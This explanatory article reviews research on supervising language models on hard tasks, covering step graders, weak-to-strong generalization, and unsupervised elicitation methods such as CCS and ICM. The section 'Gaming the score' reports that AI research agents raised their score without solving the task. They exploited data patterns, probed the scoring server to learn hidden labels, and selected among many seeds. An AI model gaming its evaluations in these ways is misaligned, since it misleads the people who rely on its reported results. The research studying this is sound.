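The grader trained on MATH lost 24 points between the easiest set and the hardest, but so did Qwen2.5-72B, which nobody had trained specifically on those step labels. Much of the decline therefore probably reflects how hard the solutions are to grade, rather than a failure to generalise. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) provides some more direct evidence that training on easier problems can carry over to harder ones. In it, a small grader trained only on MATH beat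 a comparable one on both olympiad sets, even though its average score was slightly lower.

Final answers also become less useful for training graders as problems get harder. Among solutions that reached the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in the reasoning of 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on the harder Omni-MATH. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had GPT-5.4 check one solution with the right answer for each of 195 hard geometry problems. It judged the reasoning sound in only 12. An outcome grader trained on solutions like these learns to accept bad reasoning.

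A grader's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the work. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both solvers and graders. On harder problems, the graders rejected more of the correct solutions but did not consistently catch more or fewer of the wrong ones. Stronger solvers' mistakes were harder to catch. So a grader that works well at the start of training may become less reliable simply because the solver has improved.

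This may help explain a steep drop in grading scores that Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Hard2Verify*. They collected olympiad solutions written by GPT-5 and two other leading models of the time, and paid experts to mark every step. A 72-billion-parameter step grader scored 37.3 at finding the first mistake in these solutions, down from 78.3 on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. The weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 scored 69.7 without special training as a grader. Part of the drop may come from stricter marking, since the experts also failed steps that were true but not properly justified.

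A model can be good at solving problems without being good at grading solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models, since overtaken, on university and doctoral-level proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best of 11 models at writing the undergraduate proofs, but as a grader it rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones, while accepting 96.4% of valid ones. In the arithmetic above, a grader with those rates would pass 19 of the 20 right solutions to hard problems and 609 of the 980 wrong ones. These proofs were harder to grade than usual, however, because Kong and colleagues had picked ones on which an automatic grader kept changing its verdict.

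They then trained a 35-billion-parameter grader and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs did. It scored 82.1 on proofs held out of its training and clearly beat GPT-5.5, the best proof-writer in their tests. Its training used about 2,000 proofs annotated by experts, so the grader was trained and tested on the same kind of hard work.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a way to keep training a proof grader without new human labels. The developers used more computation to check each new proof, which let them label proofs that were harder to verify. They then trained the grader further on those labels. This resembles the way Lee and colleagues extended addition a digit at a time, and it carries the same risk. If the grader consistently misses one kind of gap in a proof, its labels will train the next grader to miss it too.

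## What happens when the labels on hard tasks are wrong?

If the company trained a model on its reviewers' unreliable marks for long programs, it couldn't measure the effect on the model, because nobody has the correct marks. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the reviewers with a small language model. The small model makes mistakes on questions that researchers can answer, so they can see how many of those mistakes a larger model learns when trained on its answers.

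They followed three steps for each dataset:

1. Fine-tune a small base model on correct labels for half of the examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the other half, then fine-tune a large base model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. The models came from the GPT-4 family and have all since been overtaken. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

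| Task | What the model had to judge | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes/no questions on ethics, common sense, science and so on | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
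| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers people preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination. On the language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. The research group EleutherAI later used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion. The student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

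Reward modelling gave the worst results of the three tasks. It is also the closest to the company's problem, because developers use reward models to train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

### Letting the student disagree

Fine-tuning normally pushes the student's answer towards the supervisor's label, whether or not the label is right. Burns and colleagues added what they call a confidence loss, which also pushes the student towards its own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no. The combined target is

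target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 0.3 and the student puts it at 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the student down towards 0.3. If the student's rounded answer is instead given a weight α of 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer stays "yes". α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so that the student has time to learn from the labels what the question is.

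With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse when the two models were close in size. EleutherAI found it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. However, their models were in the size range where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect.

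Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounded to "yes", to stop the rounding from favouring one answer. That works for datasets with equal numbers of each answer, but not for writing programs. The method also strengthens any mistake the student is already confident about. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns of this kind of failure, in which a student becomes confidently wrong on examples that its supervisor doesn't understand.

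On chess, the students had trouble when they were much larger than their supervisors, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate models to the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping gave only small gains on the language datasets and none on reward modelling, but a larger gap in size hadn't been the problem on those tasks.

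Extra training on the text of the conversations helped with reward modelling. The text included both good and bad answers, with no labels to tell them apart. This training was meant to make the relevant concepts more salient to the model, and it raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10–20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best possible time brought the total to 30–40%, but Burns and colleagues needed the true answers to find that time, and they call this cheating.

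One way to filter out wrong labels is to train only on those the supervisor is most confident about. This helped when about 60% of all its labels were right, but stopped helping at around 70–80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter, which learns to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is correct. The filter needs some examples with true labels, so the company would have to train it on short programs and hope that it also worked on long ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the weak supervisor as a critic when its labels are unreliable.

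### Which mistakes the student copies

Students often got better early in training and then worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy could start to fall before it had seen every example once. Burns and colleagues explain this as the student first learning the task and then learning the supervisor's errors. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language datasets. With unlimited labels, they expect a student trained by plain fine-tuning to imitate its supervisor perfectly, including the errors. Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression implies the same when the errors are consistent.

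Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model has difficulty fitting a small model's errors, at least with limited data.

One experiment on science questions tested this explanation by changing the kind of errors in the labels. The supervisor was a simple classifier that used some of a network's internal features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor's judgements, and it hardly improved on them. When the labels instead contained the same number of random mistakes, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

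In another experiment, each question ended with a sentence giving the supervisor's opinion of whether the answer was correct, so the model could imitate the supervisor just by reading that sentence. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

So two supervisors with equal accuracy can produce very different students. The company would want to know how many of its reviewers' marks are wrong and whether its model can predict which ones.

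### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a student must improve on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to copy it. Their theorem is about predicting numbers, with error measured as the average squared difference:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

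Both errors are measured against the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's labels.

Suppose a carpenter charges £10 per metre for shelves, so a one-metre shelf costs £10 and a two-metre shelf costs £20. The supervisor labels them £15 and £20, so its mean squared error is (25 + 0) / 2 = 12.5. The student can learn only a fixed price per metre. The best fit to these labels is £11 per metre, so the student predicts £11 and £22. The misfit between its predictions and the labels is (16 + 4) / 2 = 10. The student's error against the true prices is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

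If the supervisor had charged £12 per metre for everything, the student would have learned the same rate and improved on none of the supervisor's prices. A student flexible enough to learn a separate price for each length would also have copied £15 and £20 exactly.

In the proof, each possible set of predictions is a point, and squared error is squared distance. Training takes the student to the reachable point nearest to the supervisor's labels, and the truth is also a reachable point. From the student's final point, the directions to the labels and to the truth must be at least 90 degrees apart, because otherwise the student could get closer to the labels by moving towards the truth. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

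This requires that the student can represent the true rule and that it finds the best fit over all cases, not just a sample. The rules it can learn must also form a convex set, meaning that if it can learn two rules, it can learn any weighted average of them. That holds when training changes only a network's last layer, but not in general when training changes the whole network. A second theorem relaxes the first two requirements but adds some error. The supervisor's errors can be of any kind.

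The theorem doesn't cover yes/no questions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends it to other measures of error, but doesn't guarantee that accuracy will rise as those errors fall.

In Charikar and colleagues' tests on predicting molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit but did not match it exactly. For one property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, the student's average error exceeded the simple theorem's limit by 0.04 to 0.17 with each of the eight supervisors, presumably because real models meet the theorem's assumptions only roughly.

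Charikar and colleagues also swapped the models, so that the better one supervised the worse one. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. If the company's model disagreed with its reviewers on many long programs, the company couldn't tell from the disagreement alone whether the model had become more accurate than the reviewers or had failed to learn the task.

Other theories give different reasons why a student might fail to copy its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier theories into three groups: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training penalises complicated rules more heavily, or its training stops early. The paper adds a case with none of these advantages, where the student sees too few labels to reproduce the supervisor exactly.

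The gains can be large. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found conditions in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, so cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. They also found conditions with no improvement. Their networks have two layers and fixed random features, so those rates may not hold for a language model.

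### What pretraining contributes

The theorem applies only if the student can represent the truth. In language models, that ability comes largely from pretraining. One way to see this is to take copies of a model from different points in pretraining and train each on the same flawed labels.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two open models saved during pre-training, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A smaller model labelled which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless, and a simple classifier learned from those labels using each copy's internal activations. The classifier failed to beat the smaller model with roughly the first 15 copies of Pythia, but did beat it with later copies, until its accuracy levelled off and began to fluctuate.

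Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, which suggests a sudden change, but they also describe the improvement after the early copies as progressive. Pythia's developers saved copies more often at the start, so the first 15 cover only about 3% of its pretraining. A network trained on so little text isn't a strong model yet, so it is unlikely to beat a fully trained supervisor.

Copies did better after training on flawed labels when a simple probe could read the correct answers more accurately from their activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in performance, and it was a better predictor than the copy's accuracy at predicting text. This fits the idea that weak labels elicit a concept the model already has. But fitting the probe requires correct labels, so the company couldn't use it on long programs to find out in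 advance whether its model was ready.

A 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who already knows the language learns the subject without picking up the typos, because they don't match what the reader expects. The comparison works less well for mistakes that look plausible.

Most of these experiments test the student on the same kind of questions the supervisor labelled. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain training on weak labels fails when the kind of question changes, and often leaves the student worse than its supervisors. The company would face the same problem if it trained on marked programs of one kind and then took orders for another.

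### Correct labels on easy tasks only

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues also trained models on easy tasks only, with correct labels.

The chess experiments measured difficulty by the Elo ratings that a puzzle website calculates from how often human players solve each puzzle. Models fine-tuned on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300 improved on the average puzzle, and often on puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse. This looks similar to what Kordi and colleagues later found on exam questions, where the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew.

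Results on the language datasets were better but harder to interpret. Burns and colleagues first rated each question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. Including harder questions in a training set of the same size generally raised accuracy, though large models often did well after training on easy questions alone. Training on the 30% of questions that GPT-4 judged easiest also gave very good results, but GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even when the extra text made them easier to answer. If its ratings were partly noise, the "easy" set would have included hard questions too.

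### How the experiment differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues describe two differences between their experiment and people supervising models more capable than themselves. Both could make their results too optimistic.

One difference between the experiment and future training is imitation saliency, or how easily a model can learn to imitate its supervisor. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so it could easily learn to copy its human supervisors' mistakes. The students in the experiment hadn't been trained to predict what small language models say, and the larger students seemed to be worse at it. Imitation was therefore less of a danger for them than it would be for a model with human supervisors. People may also make different kinds of mistakes from small models. The experiment that printed the supervisor's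 opinion in each question tested an extreme case of easy imitation, and almost all the gain disappeared.

The other difference is pretraining leakage, meaning that GPT-4's pretraining data probably included text similar to the test questions. GPT-4 had already seen people answer science questions correctly before it was trained on a small model's imperfect labels for that task. A model with superhuman abilities can't have seen examples of them in human writing. It may have acquired them through reinforcement learning or by working things out from other data, and Burns and colleagues think such knowledge may be harder to elicit.

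One experiment avoids this leakage by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for newer vision networks that had learned from images without any category labels.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

So a student can beat its supervisor without being trained on examples of people doing the task. But the networks had been trained on many ordinary images, and people can easily recognise the categories, so this doesn't show that a model would reveal knowledge that no person has.

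The LessWrong essay draws a stronger conclusion from the leakage problem. If weak labels work by pointing the student to something it saw in pretraining, they should only be able to elicit work about as good as the best in its pretraining data. The essay also points out that the student can imitate the weak supervisor more easily if it was pretrained on a lot of the supervisor's writing. This problem is worst for human supervisors, because humans wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

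### Nine copies of Claude search for better methods

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train on weak labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each with a different vague suggestion of where to start. They wrote code, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. A supervisor model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the labels for a student model with 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

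Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. After another five days, the nine agents reached 0.97, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they worked far more hours and could invent new methods, while the human researchers had tuned existing ones.

One of the agents' methods scored 0.75. It kept only the half of the weak labels that best matched the student's internal representations, so that examples the student represented similarly had similar labels. Another method, which scored 0.78, estimated how often the supervisor was wrong on different kinds of example. It combined that estimate with the untrained student's predictions to produce corrected labels, trained the student on them, and repeated the process. Both methods rely on the student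 already having reasonably good information about the answer.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let the agents submit predictions as often as they liked. Each time, a server compared the predictions with the true labels and returned the gap recovered. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. Choosing the best of many attempts this way inflates the final score.

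Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The researchers applied the two leading methods to new datasets, changing only their settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code, where the human researchers' methods recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

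Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. Claude Sonnet 4's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew out those preferences badly because they asked only for a one-letter choice, and they hadn't yet tried letting the model reason first.

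### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer.
- In coding, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out which model had written each program, and which models were usually right.
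- Some agents changed one prediction at a time and resubmitted. If the score went up, they knew the new answer was correct. They used this to learn the labels of the five examples they were least sure about.
- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, picked the model with the best score, and used it to train the next set of models.

Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they changed the set-up to prevent them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

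Testing on less familiar examples didn't always expose the problem. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. The researchers recommend testing every method on entirely new datasets, and people need to read the methods as well as the scores. Anyone who saw only the gap recovered, for example, would think that choosing the most common answer was an excellent way of learning from weak labels.

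A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), used agents to train models against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model's scores on those ten problems came close to the released model's. The study doesn't extend that finding to alignment in general.

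Automated research of this kind works best when there is a trustworthy score. For long programs, the company would have to score the agents' methods against its reviewers' marks, so the best-scoring method would be the one that agreed most closely with the reviewers, including where they were wrong. EleutherAI similarly concluded from its own experiments that even if a model generalises as people want, someone has to verify this with a signal more reliable than its training labels.

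## Can a model be steered on hard tasks with no labels there at all?

The company could avoid its reviewers' mistakes on long programs by ignoring their marks and looking for the answers in the model itself. This is called unsupervised elicitation, and it relies on true answers helping to predict one another. If a program deletes files without asking, then "this program never deletes files without asking" is false, and "this program is safe on a shared computer" is probably false too. Labels with mistakes in them should predict one another less well, so a search for the set of labels that predict one another best might find the true ones.

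### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true. The researchers run the model on both texts and record its internal activations at the end of each.

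The activations differ partly because the texts end in different words. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". It then trains a truth probe, which gives each text a probability of being true. There are no labels to fit, so training minimises this quantity instead:

(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

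The consistency part, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could do this by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence part, on the right, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Some possible answers for the question about cats would score as follows.

| p_yes | p_no | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
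| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the probe assigns a probability of 1 to the claim that cats are not mammals, and its score is still perfect. CCS sorts statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues reported results for whichever choice gave the higher accuracy, although they also described a way to choose without labels.

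Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap. It also held up when prompts began with wrongly answered questions. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. (Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.)

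### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect CCS score by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question is more than ten words long. It would give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every long question, and do the reverse for every short one. Its score would be perfect because the two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the probe would always be confident.

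The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to tell the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. Two simpler methods had done the same, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most.

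They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. In another experiment, Alice's opinion was only implied. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always misclassifying those about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer. Those probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

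These methods find the model's most salient feature, meaning whatever it represents most strongly, which may not be truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that replace CCS to have the same problem, because a capable model needs to represent what various people believe, and those beliefs are also largely consistent. Stricter consistency checks might rule out the banana and shed feature but not Alice's opinion. Similarly, in the diamond example, a human simulator can be as consistent as a direct translator.

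### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to get past this with a stricter idea of fitting together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the labels with the highest score, where

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, ICM gives the model all the labelled examples except one and records the probability the model assigns to the remaining example's label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The weight α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions.

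They illustrate it with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Calling the first two both true would be a contradiction. No ordinary idea of harmlessness would lead to calling both honesty and test-hacking the harmless options, although doing so is not a contradiction. If the model gave each of these four labels a probability of 20% after seeing the others, the mutual predictability would be 4 × ln 0.2, or about −6.4. Labels that favour honesty and correct code might get 90% each, for a higher total of about −0.4, so they would be chosen.

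Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label eight examples at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Fix any contradictions this causes by choosing the consistent labels with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If it has fallen, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
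5. Repeat from step 2.

The labels can then serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for fine-tuning. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates mutual predictability to the probability the model assigns to the whole list of labels when it processes them in order. The two are close when there are many examples that depend only weakly on each other. ICM therefore tends to select the labels that the model rates most probable as a whole, and it works if those labels are also true.

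Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 base models with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics and 70 billion for the rest.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on human-supplied or correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
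| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | Not reported | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog-post task was meant to be one where models do much better than people. Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues estimated human accuracy at 60%. ICM reached about 80%, so it wasn't limited by what people could judge.

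They also designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined someone with an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the right answer was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't favour poems about the sun. A developer with unusual preferences would still have to specify them.

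In a larger trial, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on those labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the trial doesn't show whether people would have agreed with its scores.

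### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested which parts of ICM mattered. Even a prompt with randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the performance gap between asking the base model directly and giving it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach a task, so these examples must mostly show the model what kind of question it faces and how to answer.

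A simple procedure recovered 83–100% of the same gap. The model answered some questions, the researchers removed contradictions, and the resulting answers became the examples in the next prompt. Much of ICM's success therefore came from tasks where the model's ability was easy to elicit, with little need for ICM's elaborate search.

They also found problems with two of the best results. On TruthfulQA, the rule for finding contradictions had used the correct answers. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule required the model to give all three the same label. If the model correctly labelled London as wrong, it would therefore label the other two correctly as well, even if it couldn't have done so without the rule.

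On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% accuracy by asking the base model directly, compared with about 78% when they gave it many correct labels. The model therefore had most of its advantage over people before any elicitation. They couldn't reproduce ICM's result on this task, even with the original settings. Its labels reached about 65% accuracy and then fell to about 60%. On Alpaca, the labels reached 75% and then fell to 46%, and without correct labels nobody would know when to stop running ICM.

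Shrivastava and colleagues also increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Accuracy with correct labels rose by about ten percentage points, but the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to nearly chance. The researchers suggest that the larger sets taught the model something new, which unsupervised elicitation can't do.

### Tests closer to the real problem

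All these tests were easier than real hard tasks because truth was usually the most salient feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages one at a time.

They tested CCS, PCA and prompts filled with the model's own earlier answers, which had worked about as well as ICM with much less computation. They also trained an easy-to-hard probe on correctly labelled statements that one number is larger than another, then used it on the hard questions. None of the methods used written reasoning to judge a statement. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (8B) or 70 billion (70B) parameters.

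| What the method had to judge | What made it harder | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem is right | A professor's opinion, extra punctuation or a change of tense, attached to a random solution | 8B |
| Whether a political statement is accurate (LIAR) | Each statement also leans left or right | 8B |
| Whether an online comment is sexually explicit (Civil Comments) | Comments may also be toxic | 8B |
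| Whether a GSM8K solution is right | Anywhere from none to all of the training solutions were right | 8B |
| Whether a sequence of ten computer commands is malicious (Ctrl-Z) | 50%, 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe | 8B and 70B |
| Whether a GSM8K solution or a political opinion is correct | The opinions have no correct answer | 70B |

#### A feature more salient than truth

In the mathematics test, some prompts included a line such as "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is 12". The professor agreed with right and wrong solutions equally often, so the opinion was useless for telling them apart. Most methods still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within five points of their usual accuracy when the distraction was extra punctuation, and within two when it was a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion lowered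 accuracy more because the model represents opinions more strongly than punctuation or grammar.

Naming the wanted feature in the prompt was not enough to make the answers match that feature best. When the prompt asked whether a political statement was accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions combined many PCA probes. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers mostly matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Only the prompts filled with the model's own answers avoided this.

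*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had already proposed sorting the activations into groups and normalising each group separately, to remove features like Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues tried this with the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

#### Unbalanced training data

If nearly all the programs a company sees are harmless, its training examples will be too. This could break CCS, which subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations to remove the effect of the last word. When every solution in the training set is right, every text that calls a solution right is true, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false. CCS and PCA did much worse in this case. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, but there they did as well as usual or better.

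Results were poorer on the computer commands. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. The proportion of safe commands couldn't affect this probe because it had trained only on numbers. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS with balanced training data reached 0.75.

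The methods also had trouble when the commands were balanced. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length. Another possible distraction was that more than half of the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones, included a command written by a weaker model.

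#### Questions without a definite answer

Some of the company's questions may have no right answer, or be too hard for the model. A good method would give a middling score in either case. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing mathematics solutions with opinions, such as a claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty.

They calculated what share of the variation in all the scores came from the mathematics. The share would be near 100% if a method gave very high or low scores to solutions and similar, middling scores to opinions. It would be 50% if the scores for both looked the same. It was under 60% for every method, including some that ranked right solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time. Some purely unsupervised methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. When the prompts were filled with the model's own answers,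 the model ended up calling every liberal opinion correct.

None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tested did well under all three conditions. They didn't test ICM itself, fine-tuning or any of the methods for learning from weak supervisors, so one of those might do better.

### Why adding easy labels helped only partly

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of combining the approaches, and both helped sometimes but not reliably. Combining them seems promising because the unlabelled hard questions show which features are salient there, and labels on easy questions could rule out the wrong ones. One method trained a single probe on both the CCS objective for the hard questions and the correct labels for the number comparisons. The other combined up to 256 probes, giving more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons.

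One likely reason is that, as in the diamond example, the easy labels fit more than one rule. The comparisons of two numbers don't mention a professor and have no political slant, so a probe could track the truth about numbers and the professor's opinion about everything else, and still satisfy both parts of its training.

Combining many probes has a different weakness. It works only if some of them track truth on the hard questions and the weighting picks those out. Letting the probes vote, which Canavan and colleagues also tried, favours whatever most of them track. Weighting them by their success on numbers favours probes that are good at numbers, whether or not they track truth on the hard questions. The combined PCA probes that resisted political leaning did no better than other methods on toxic comments.

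### What a probe shows about what a model knows

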